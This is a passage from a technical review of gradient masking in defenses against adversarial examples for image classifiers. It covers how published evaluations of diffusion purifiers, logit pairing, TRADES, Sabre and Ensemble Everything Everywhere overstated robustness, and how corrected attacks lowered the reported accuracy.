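- **Mixed step sizes.** The code for DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, ran the purifier in small steps but computed the gradient as if it had taken larger ones.

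Earlier attacks also averaged only 10 to 20 random draws, although the variation between gradient estimates kept falling until about 64.

Kassis and colleagues measured the effects of these errors on single images, and only inferred that the mismatched times probably affected earlier attacks. They also describe the resulting gradients as nearly orthogonal to the true ones, but an error as large as the true gradient doesn't prove this. A gradient of the right length that is off by 60° would have an error of the same size.

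Their attack results are better evidence. Liu and co-authors had also used checkpointing against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They purified each finished adversarial example 20 times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier got any of the 20 purified images wrong. They reported an accuracy of 56.3%, which fell to 30.9% with corrected code and the same rule. For GDMP, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 10.6%.

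Exact gradients had a much smaller advantage over a good approximation. When Kassis and colleagues purified each finished example only once, DiffPure's accuracy was 48.1%, about the same as under the surrogate attack, although they used ten steps instead of 200. In a stricter comparison, in which the defense took a majority vote over ten purifications, accuracy was 43.8% under the surrogate attack and 39.5% with exact gradients, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

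MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising, so the loss depends on the input only through that guidance. An attack that ignores the guidance when computing gradients therefore gets no gradient with respect to the input. The defense's reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%, but it fell to 25.8% when the gradient computation included the guidance, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

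### Whether the gradient had vanished

*DiffAttack* attributed the difficulty of attacking diffusion purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. It added a loss at intermediate steps to give part of the gradient a shorter path. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued instead that averaging over all random draws produces a poor gradient, and they focused on the draws most vulnerable to attack.

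Neither the extra losses nor the selective attack gave a consistent advantage once Kassis and colleagues had corrected the gradients. Under a majority vote of ten, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.5% against plain AutoAttack, 39.5% with the extra losses, and 38.3% against the selective attack. GDMP's accuracy, in the same order, was 16.8%, 14.5% and 25.4%. On ImageNet, the extra losses weakened the attack by more than nine points.

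So the gradient through 100 denoising steps seems to be usable without special treatment, and the long loop mainly caused trouble by leading testers to use approximations and complicated code. If so, DiffPure is more a case of badly set-up attacks than of masking, although its design made those mistakes likely.

Kassis and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the defense's weakness. The denoising network is itself open to attack, but the argument that purification returns an image to the manifold depends on that network working correctly on attacked inputs. They prove that an attacker who averages gradients through the purifier steers it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Much the same holds for any differentiable randomized defense, so the theorem does not show how far an attacker can get within a given bound, which has to be measured experimentally.

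### What robustness remains

The table gives the results of Kassis and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent. The attack ran for up to 100 steps and stopped at its first success. The columns differ in how many times the purifier ran at each step and in what counted as a success.

| Defense | One run, wrong | 128 runs, any wrong | 128 runs, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 35.2 | 17.6 | 47.7 |
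| GDMP | 8.6 | 5.5 | 32.8 |
| MimicDiffusion | not reported | 4.3 | 27.7 |

The middle column overstates the perturbation's effect, because stopping the attack at the first error also counts the defense's ordinary mistakes as successes. Here the defense has up to 12,800 chances to make such a mistake, and a single run misclassifies about 11% of clean images. The column is still relevant where an attacker can keep trying, as with a spam filter.

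The majority vote largely removes this problem, and DiffPure's accuracy under it is at most about 48%. The margin of error is around six points because the test used only 256 images. In Lee and Kim's comparison, adversarially trained networks of the same architecture scored about 66% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 30% to 33% with votes over eight runs.

Larger tests are slow. With 128 purifications, computing one gradient takes about 53 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so 100 gradient steps take almost an hour and a half per image.

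Kassis and colleagues also reduced the accuracy of both DiffPure and GDMP to between 0% and 3.1% under a majority vote, using smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels. This attack limits how different the image looks, as measured by a neural network trained on similarity, but not the change to each pixel. The defenses therefore fail under another threat model, but this result does not lower their accuracy figures for the per-pixel limit of 8/255.

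An attacker may not need the gradient of the purifier under attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* computed attacks on a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and transferred them to other purifiers in front of the same classifier. On ImageNet-style photographs at 4/255, 63.6% of the attacks fooled DiffPure, compared with only 15.8% when the attack used BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier's gradient. The paper explains that the identity is a poor approximation because a diffusion purifier noticeably alters even clean images.

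*Purify++* (2023) appeared seven months after Lee and Kim's study but still used BPDA with averaging as its strong adaptive attack. *ADBM* (2024) accepted that the adjoint attack was flawed and added that the surrogate attack was also insufficient because it does not compute the full gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adjusts the amount of noise to each image, but its defense was the most vulnerable of the five diffusion purifiers in the transfer test, with an attack success rate of 91.2%.

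Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could use random dynamics that attackers cannot see. The transfer attacks are evidence against this idea, because they used no information about the target purifier and still fooled all five diffusion purifiers more than half the time.

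## Logit pairing and TRADES: masking produced by an added loss term

Adversarial logit pairing and TRADES produce ordinary networks that are differentiable and have no randomness, so their design, unlike a diffusion purifier's, doesn't show where the gradient might go wrong. Both methods train with multi-step attacks, which usually prevents the masking that training with single-step attacks causes. But they also add a loss term that penalizes the network for giving different outputs for an image and its attacked version. Some of the resulting networks have a loss surface so uneven that PGD at its usual settings misses adversarial examples that longer or repeated runs find.

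### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to make adversarial training work on ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training gives an image and its attacked version the same label, but it does not tell the network that these two are more alike than any other two images of that class. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds this information to the loss:

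J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D( z(xᵢ), z(x̃ᵢ) )

J is the usual loss on a batch of m clean images xᵢ and their attacked versions x̃ᵢ. z(x) denotes the logits for image x, D grows with the distance between two sets of logits, and λ is the weight of the new term.

In the ImageNet tests, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and aimed for a particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy with pairing and 3.9% without it, under the strongest of several attacks of at most ten steps. Accuracy under transferred attacks was 46.7%, so the white-box attacks were stronger, as they should be, and the transfer test showed no sign of masking.

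As a control, Kannan and colleagues also trained networks without any attack, pairing the logits of two random clean images, usually from different classes. To their surprise, this clean logit pairing seemed to make networks highly robust on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Logit squeezing, which only penalizes large logits, did even better on MNIST. These results should have looked odd, because it is hard to see why giving a 3 and an 8 similar logits would protect a network from perturbations.

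### More steps, then more starting points

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps in the released attack code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% at a perturbation bound of 16/255 and made the network assign 98.6% of images to the class the attacker had chosen. The attack needed more steps than it did on an undefended network, but at this bound it reduced both networks' accuracy to near 0%. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface for the defended network, sometimes with a hollow close to the image.

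Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from unreleased networks. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released network is not robust, but it only casts doubt on the published 27.9%. The released network had also learned its labels only from clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended a mixture of clean and attacked images.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also tested the mixture and the two methods that need less computation. They first searched for the best step size and number of steps, then ran the attack again from many random starting points. The table gives some of their results, in percent, on 1,000 images per dataset. The bound was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets, and the attacks on Tiny ImageNet targeted a random wrong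 class. The standard attack used 40 steps on MNIST and 10 elsewhere. The long attack used larger steps, 200 on MNIST and 400 elsewhere. The last column shows results for the long attack repeated from 10,000 starting points on MNIST and 100 elsewhere.

| Dataset | Training | Standard attack | Long attack | Long attack, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
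| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with ALP | 19.0 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ALP, released network | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
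| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training with ALP | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

Under the standard attack on CIFAR-10, squeezing looks much better than adversarial training, but it has almost no robustness under the strongest attack. Clean logit pairing does no better. The results for ALP are less clear. It brought no measurable gain when networks trained only on attacked images. When half of the training images were clean, as Kannan and colleagues recommended, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST, from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Pairing may restore some of the robustness that a network loses by training on clean images. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gain was real or came from the distorted loss surface.

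The number of starting points matters because, for some images, only a few of them lead to an adversarial example. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, a tester who tries 100 has a 90% chance of missing the adversarial example, while one who tries 10,000 will almost certainly find it. Using SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did not remove the need for many starts. SPSA estimates the slope from the loss at randomly perturbed inputs, so the same bumps in the loss surface hinder it, and a single run left the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy.

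### How pairing can distort the loss surface

The ALP penalty applies only at the point where the training attack stops. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 logits at the clean image, and the attack stops on a small bump in the loss where the lead is 3.8. Further away but still within the bound, the lead is −2, so an adversarial example exists. A penalty equal to the squared change in the lead would be 0.04 where the attack stopped and 36 at the adversarial example. Training uses only the first value, so a network that traps the attack can get about as low a penalty as a robust one. Single-step training has the same degenerate minimum, but the longer attack used here is harder to trap.

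Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need another explanation because they use no attack in training. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss of these networks and found many local maxima, but did not identify what caused them.

### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a similar loss with a firmer theoretical basis. They split a network's robust error into two parts. One is its error on clean inputs. The other is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. TRADES has a term for each:

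min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ]

Here f(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 or 6, and 6 has become the usual choice on CIFAR-10. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, still uses β = 6 for its TRADES baseline.

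In ALP, the training attack maximizes the classification loss, but in TRADES it maximizes the same divergence that the loss penalizes. The TRADES attack never uses the true label, so its perturbation can't leak the label as FGSM's can. Zhang and colleagues also proved, for two classes, that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on the robust error. However, the proof requires the true maximum over δ, and training on CIFAR-10 replaces it with ten PGD steps. If those steps fall short of the maximum, the guarantee no longer applies. At the clean image, the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, a small masking problem that the attack avoids by starting from a slightly noisy copy.

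The network that Zhang and colleagues released shows little sign of masking. With β = 6 and a bound of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 56.61% under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. Croce and Hein lowered this to 53.08% with AutoAttack, a drop of 3.35 percentage points, compared with 3.00 for Mądry and colleagues' network. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy only to 59.43%, so the gradients were useful for finding adversarial examples. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports similar stability for TRADES-AWP, a variant that also perturbs the weights during training. Its accuracy was 59.22% under 20 steps and 59.08% under 500. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) concluded from such agreement between attacks that TRADES does not suffer from masking.

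### TRADES runs that look too robust

That conclusion holds for the networks tested but not for every network trained with TRADES. Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that some training runs end with far higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. They call the effect probabilistic because, with identical settings, one random seed may produce a masked network and another a sound one. Smaller batches, a higher learning rate and a lower β all make it more likely, and it is more common on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Square Attack does more damage than PGD to masked networks, whereas it did less than PGD to the released network.

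Masking gets worse when β, the weight of the added term, is lower. Li and colleagues attribute the masking to a conflict between the two loss terms. The first drives the outputs for different classes apart, and the second holds the outputs around each image together. When β is low, the second term is weak, and a network can reduce the total loss more by separating the classes sharply while keeping outputs similar only at the points the attack reaches.

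To detect this during training, they use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which Yisen Wang and co-authors had introduced in 2019 to measure how well a training attack has converged. For an attacked image x′ with loss gradient g, it is

FOSC(x′) = ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ| − Σᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · gᵢ

Each pixel contributes how much more the loss would rise if the attacker moved that pixel to its best permitted value and the slope stayed the same. With ε = 8 units and a slope of 2, a pixel already at +8 contributes 0, an unmoved pixel 16, and a pixel at −8 contributes 32. A high total means that PGD stopped although the gradient still pointed to a higher loss, as happens on a bumpy surface where the slope keeps changing direction. A low total is less informative, since a defensively distilled network would score zero because its gradient rounds to zero.

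Li and colleagues also observed that some masked runs recovered on their own later in training. This led them to propose adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. The alternatives are to use safer settings or restart training. The proposal is plausible because noise also stabilizes single-step training, but noise alone doesn't guarantee that masking is avoided. Mosbach and colleagues' networks with clean logit pairing and squeezing masked their gradients even though they had trained on noisy images throughout.

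Because masking depends on the seed, a researcher who trains several networks and keeps the one with the best PGD accuracy will tend to pick a masked one, if there is one. Running AutoAttack afterwards will show that the PGD accuracy was inflated, but by then the researcher has discarded a better network.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, builds a masking check into a general testing tool. The check is also called FOSC, but it computes a different quantity, the average size of the gradient at the clean images. The tool flags two of ten public CIFAR-10 networks, including the one Wong and colleagues trained with fast single-step attacks. That flag looks like a false alarm, because in Croce and Hein's tests a gradient-based attack lowered this network's accuracy to 43.22%, while Square Attack left it at 53.32%. A large gradient may just mean that a network is easy to attack.

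Penalties of this kind are still used. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add another divergence term to losses such as TRADES and report 54.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A model trained with an added term can therefore be robust to a strong attack.

### Masking or a hard optimization problem

In the networks discussed here, the gradient is correct at every point, and giving PGD more steps and starts is enough to find most of the adversarial examples it had missed. More steps cannot help PGD against a classifier that rounds its input. Mosbach and colleagues treat their cases as masking, although one could argue that the attacker merely faces a hard optimization problem, as with any neural network. Their classification fits the definition, since the gradient is a poor guide to adversarial examples that do exist.

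The difference is probably one of degree, because gradient-based attacks miss a few adversarial examples even on sound networks. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The best gradient-based attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 93.97%. The gradient-based attack therefore missed some adversarial examples, but the proof limits how many it could have missed.

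A network's drop in accuracy under a stronger attack can be judged against the drop for an ordinary adversarially trained network. On MNIST, the long attack with many starts lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for the ordinary network and by 66 for the one trained with logit squeezing. A fixed threshold would work less well because the drop can be large even without an added term. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the common bound, adversarial training alone lost more than half of its measured robustness, presumably because ten steps are too few at that distance.

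The reported accuracy is too high whatever the problem is called, but the cause determines what the attacker should try next. The attacker needs a method such as BPDA to approximate a missing derivative, or more starts and larger steps if the loss surface is bumpy. Croce and Hein found that their self-adjusting PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on networks where the best step size was an extreme 2ε, enough to move a pixel across its whole permitted range. They attributed this to masking.

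Ten thousand attack runs of 200 steps each require two million gradients per image, 50,000 times as many as the standard attack. This is feasible for a small network on MNIST but not for a large one on ImageNet, where a tester would have to stop much sooner and might report the remaining accuracy as robustness.

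## Sabre: masking caused by errors in code

Logit pairing and TRADES can leave a network with a bumpy loss surface, but an attacker can still compute its true gradient and search for longer. The attacks on Sabre failed because of small faults in the code for the attack and the defense. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented Sabre at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference. The defense filters an image according to its spectrum, its breakdown into coarse and fine detail, to remove adversarial noise. It then reconstructs the image and passes it to an ordinary classifier.

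Carlini (2024) broke Sabre four times in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, because Diallo and Patras kept revising it. Each of the first three breaks required changing a single line of code.

### Results that could not be right

Some of Sabre's original results were impossible. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* gives its reported accuracy on MNIST as 92.66% at a perturbation bound of 0.5. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so it is at most 0.5 from mid-grey, and the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. Whatever label the classifier gives that square will be right for only about one digit in ten. This attack needs no gradient and no knowledge of the defense. Carlini's (2024) blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives the claimed accuracy at this bound as "over 60%", which is also impossible.

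In another set of results, Sabre's accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on clean images. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre removes noise from its inputs, which makes the classifier more accurate. Carlini answered that in that case doing nothing would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. Noise removal doesn't explain why Sabre does better on attacked images than on clean ones, though it might explain why Sabre beats an undefended classifier.

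A year before Sabre, S&P had accepted another defense paper with errors in its evaluation. It reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time with a perturbation bound of 2.5, even though a bound of 1 already lets the attacker swap any image for any other. It also reported that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image would still fail, although almost all MNIST digits fit entirely inside that area. Carlini argues that reviewers could have caught such errors by reading the results, without running any code.

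### An approximation that was not needed

The first error was in the evaluation's use of BPDA, which replaces a function's derivative with another function's when computing the gradient. The released code applied BPDA to Sabre's entire preprocessing step, so the attack never used that step's own derivative. Sabre was supposed to be differentiable end to end, which would make BPDA unnecessary. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper and left the rest of the attack unchanged, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

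BPDA usually approximates a preprocessor with the identity function when computing gradients, which can make an attack fail even against a simple filter. Suppose the filter replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the classifier's loss has a slope of 3 with respect to the first filtered pixel and −1 with respect to the second. Differentiating through the filter gives a slope of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for both original pixels, so PGD raises both by ε, which raises their average by ε and the loss by 2ε. With the identity function, the slopes stay at 3 and −1, so PGD raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε, leaving their average and the loss unchanged.

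With the identity, the slopes are 3 and −1, so PGD raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves the average and the loss unchanged. Further steps do the same, because the classifier still receives the same filtered image. Sabre's filter is more complicated, but an attack that ignores it can also waste its perturbation on changes that the filter removes.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends attacking a differentiable defense as a whole, including any preprocessing. It also criticizes the common habit of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to the new one. BPDA may have seemed a reasonable choice here because it had worked against JPEG compression, using the identity to approximate the preprocessing in the backward pass.

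### A rounding function that slopes the wrong way

Diallo and Patras responded that their released code was incomplete and published a new version. It contained a component, not described in their paper, that rounds values with a supposedly differentiable function. The number of decimal places depends on ε. The function rounds to whole numbers at ε = 0.3, the usual bound for MNIST, and to one decimal place at ε = 8/255.

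Ordinary rounding has a derivative of zero between its jumps. The new function has a small negative slope there instead. If R(x) is x rounded to the nearest tenth and c is a small positive constant, a function of this kind is

r(x) = R(x) − c · (x − R(x))

Suppose c = 0.1, the original pixel value is 0.63 and the attacker may change it by 0.031. The loss rises with r(x), and the classifier makes an error once r(x) exceeds 0.65.

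| Input x | Ordinary rounding | r(x) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.599 | 0.6 | 0.6001 | correct |
| 0.630 | 0.6 | 0.5970 | correct |
| 0.649 | 0.6 | 0.5951 | correct |
| 0.651 | 0.7 | 0.7049 | wrong |
| 0.661 | 0.7 | 0.7039 | wrong |

At 0.63 the slope of r is −0.1, so PGD lowers the pixel to 0.599, the edge of the permitted range. This raises r(x) by 0.003, as the derivative predicts. All the adversarial examples are in the other direction, above 0.65, where r(x) jumps by 0.11. The function increases overall, but only through its jumps, which the derivative leaves out.

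Even an attack that starts at an adversarial example moves away from it. From 0.655, a step of 0.01 takes PGD to 0.645, where the classifier is correct again, and later steps take it further away. Making c smaller doesn't help either, since PGD uses only the sign of the slope.

Carlini fixed this by wrapping only the rounding function in BPDA. The backward pass then treats rounding as the identity, which has slope 1, so PGD moves right from 0.63 and reaches 0.661, where the classifier is wrong. This one-line change brought Sabre's robust accuracy below baseline levels. The first evaluation had failed because it used BPDA where it wasn't needed, and the second because it didn't use BPDA for the rounding function.

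A gradient-based attack may fail even if the defense is end-to-end differentiable. The rounding function has a derivative everywhere except at its jumps, and software computes that derivative correctly. But an attacker needs to know how the loss changes over a distance of about ε, and one who relies on the derivative here will get this wrong for nearly every input.

When Carlini reported the second break, Diallo and Patras said that the fix needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. The rounding may explain why. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a change of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past 0.5, so rounding to whole numbers could remove much of a perturbation. That protection would be real, but it would depend on a peculiarity of the dataset. CIFAR-10 pixel values span the whole range, so an attacker with a bound of 0.031 could push many of them across a rounding boundary,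 as with thermometer encoding. Each crossing would change the rounded value by 0.1, more than three times the change the attacker could make without rounding.

### A zero gradient and a reversed one

Carlini says he then emailed Diallo and Patras six times in six weeks to ask for the adjusted code or a description of it, and also contacted the conference's program chairs. He received neither the code nor a description, and published his findings on May 6, 2024, two weeks before the conference. The new code arrived three weeks later. It changed about 300 lines, and the Sabre paper described none of these changes.

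This version contained a discretization step, which maps values onto a fixed set of levels. Its derivative is zero, so PGD had no useful gradient. Carlini commented out that line while computing the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again. Leaving a component out of an attack completely often works badly, as it had against thermometer encoding and PixelDefend. It can work when a discretization step's output stays close to its input, because the classifier then receives almost the same image either way.

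For the fourth break, Carlini stepped against the gradient instead of along it, which reduced Sabre's accuracy to 4%. With correct gradients, this would lower the loss and make images easier to classify. The attack's success is unusually direct evidence that Sabre's gradient pointed the wrong way.

A negative slope like that of the rounding function would produce this effect. If every route from the image to the loss passes once through a function with slope −c, the gradient is −c times what it would be if the identity replaced that function. Reversing its sign therefore gives the same PGD step as BPDA with the identity. If an attacker thinks to try this, the masking is easier to undo than a zero gradient, because a reversed gradient still contains all the information the attacker needs.

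### How Diallo and Patras explained the revisions

Diallo and Patras presented the revisions as completing an unfinished code release. They said the added details, which they had left out of the conference paper for lack of space, were not fundamental to their method. Carlini considers this inconsistent. If the defense needs the added component, the paper should have described it, and if it doesn't, the version without it should have withstood the first attack.

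That objection is hard to answer, since the version without the rounding had 0% robust accuracy. Carlini acknowledges that researchers often tidy their code before publishing it and can introduce bugs in the process, so the faulty BPDA wrapper may not have been in the program that produced the paper's figures. Even so, the original evaluation must have contained an error, because no correct program could have measured 92.66% accuracy at a bound of 0.5.

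Much of what is public about their side comes from Carlini's paper, which includes their response. That paper was last revised on July 1, 2024, and there seems to have been no public reply, correction or retraction since. In March 2026, Diallo's website still listed the Sabre paper without comment.

### Masking outside the model

Carlini describes the original results as gradient masking, and they do show its symptoms. But masking is usually defined as a property of the model, and the first version of Sabre had a good gradient, which the evaluation code replaced with a bad one. This fault could not have delayed a real attacker, who would have written a different program. The rounding function and the discretization step fit the definition better, as cases of shattered gradients, because they were parts of the defense itself.

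A tester could not have found the first fault by inspecting the model or reading its description, because BPDA, a method designed to defeat masking, had caused it. A simple check is to run the attack with and without BPDA and keep the stronger result for each image. For Sabre's first version, this would have given the correct figure of 0%.

Errors are also common in attack code that many researchers share. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used Python attack libraries return the last image the attack reaches, even if only an earlier one fooled the model. In the rounding example, an attack that starts at 0.655 and ends at 0.599 would therefore count as a failure, although its starting point was already an adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues recommend keeping the best image found during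 the attack.

They also propose an automatic check for images where the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it, and recommend BPDA if the check finds any. This check would probably have detected Sabre's discretization step, but it would have given no reason to add BPDA to the first version. It would also have missed the rounding function, because that function's gradient is neither zero nor unavailable.

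Most of these bugs make a defense look stronger than it is, as did the gradient errors that Kassis and colleagues found in tests of diffusion purifiers. A bug can also make an attack look more successful than it is. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that the code for an attack on a different defense allowed perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the stated bound.

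## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: a defense that passed the standard test

The oversized perturbations that Fort reported came from an attack on Fort's own defense, Ensemble Everything Everywhere. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that, without adversarial training, the defense rivalled the best adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. A stronger attack later removed most of this robustness, and still did so after the attackers fixed their bug.

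### Noisy copies and intermediate layers

The defense first makes four copies of a 32-by-32 image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, then scales them back to full size and stacks them into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three. Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The noise is roughly three to six times as large as the 8/255 the attacker may add. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the human eye.

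They then trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer of the network, a ResNet152. When they attacked the network's final prediction, only the predictions from the last few layers' classifiers changed much. If the attack made the network label a dog as a car, most of the intermediate classifiers still labelled it a dog. Attacks on early or middle layers also mostly affected the classifiers on nearby layers.

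Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded that combining the layers would force an attacker to fool many of them at once. That is true, but each attack in this experiment was optimized to fool only one layer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how hard it is to find one small perturbation that fools most layers together.

### CrossMax on a small table of logits

The usual way to combine classifiers is to average their logits, but then an attacker can win by making one classifier extremely confident. CrossMax, the defense's own rule, limits the influence of any single classifier:

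1. From each classifier's logits, subtract that classifier's largest logit.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the largest score that any classifier now gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median score over the classifiers, or the k-th highest if they belong to layers of one network. The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose three classifiers classify a picture of a dog, and an attack has fooled the last one. The table lists the values for dog, car and cat, in that order.

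| Classifier | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 4, 2, 1 | 0, −2, −3 | 0, −2, 0 |
| Middle layer | 6, 3, 0 | 0, −3, −6 | 0, −3, −3 |
| Last layer | 2, 14, 1 | −12, 0, −13 | −12, 0, −10 |
| Combined | Mean: 4, 6.3, 0.7 | | Median: 0, −2, −3 |

The mean gives "car", because the last layer's 14 outweighs everything else. CrossMax gives "dog", the choice of the other two classifiers.

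CrossMax also changes the gradient. The dog score stays at 0 as long as two classifiers rank "dog" first, so a small change to the image doesn't affect it. The car score equals the early classifier's car logit minus its dog logit. Only these two of the nine logits affect the difference between the dog and car scores, so the gradient carries no information about how to fool the middle classifier. If the middle classifier's score for "car" rises above −2, the car score depends on that classifier instead, and the gradient jumps. With the mean, every classifier always contributes to the gradient.

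Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching. They describe it as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker", because the classifier that determines a class's score changes as the attacker tries to raise that score. But such switching can also mask the gradient.

### Why the defense was persuasive

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defense with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models, at a bound of 8/255. Their best model without adversarial training combined three of the networks described above. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

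| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model on RobustBench | 73.71 | 42.67 |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 71.88 | 48.16 |
| The same, with light adversarial training | 78.13 | 51.28 |

The CIFAR-10 results for the defense come from only 128 images. On CIFAR-100, the paper lists an accuracy of 37.32% for one of the attacks within AutoAttack, which is lower than its overall AutoAttack accuracy. The overall accuracy should not be higher than the accuracy for any single attack. The lower figure probably counts an image as an error if the network misclassified it at any point during the attack, while the higher one comes from classifying the finished images again with new random noise. If so, the network correctly classified many of the successful attack images when the noise changed.

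The pictures were perhaps even more convincing than the numbers. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce changes that look like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128/255, an attack on their network turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and turned a white cloud into the snow on a mountain. Starting from a plain grey image, the same method produced recognizable pictures of many classes.

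Ensemble Everything Everywhere also reports a test for masking, which used an adversarially trained version of the defense for CIFAR-100. The test replaced the last step of CrossMax, which took the second-highest score, with a mean. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. The paper argues that accidental masking would have caused a much larger loss. But a drop of almost 19 percentage points could also occur if the last step had been hiding adversarial examples. A more direct check is to compute adversarial examples on the version with the mean and try them on the version with CrossMax.

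### An attack built up in stages

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) ran this transfer test when they re-evaluated the defense in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that the loss around an image was full of sharp spikes, which the random noise and CrossMax both help produce. They also ran a unit test in which an adversarial example is known to exist. A sound attack should pass this test nearly every time, but the pass rate was only 60%.

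They then strengthened the attack step by step. The table gives the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from the corrected version of February 2025.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
| Transfer from a model that takes the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6 |
| The same, averaging over the defense's randomness (EOT) | 27.5 |
| Final attack, with further refinements | about 11 |

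The second row is already a warning sign, because plain PGD doesn't normally beat AutoAttack. The largest single drop came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack. The gradient of the mean apparently pushed enough classifiers in the wrong direction together to fool the full defense, even though an attacker can fool the mean by swaying just one classifier, which CrossMax guards against. As with thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning, an attack computed on a simpler model did better than one computed on the defense itself.

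On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to about 14%. All these results come from 100 test images, so the final figures have a margin of error of six or seven points. This hardly affects the main conclusion, because the gap between AutoAttack and the final attack is several times larger, but smaller differences, such as that between 32.6% and 27.5%, may not be meaningful.

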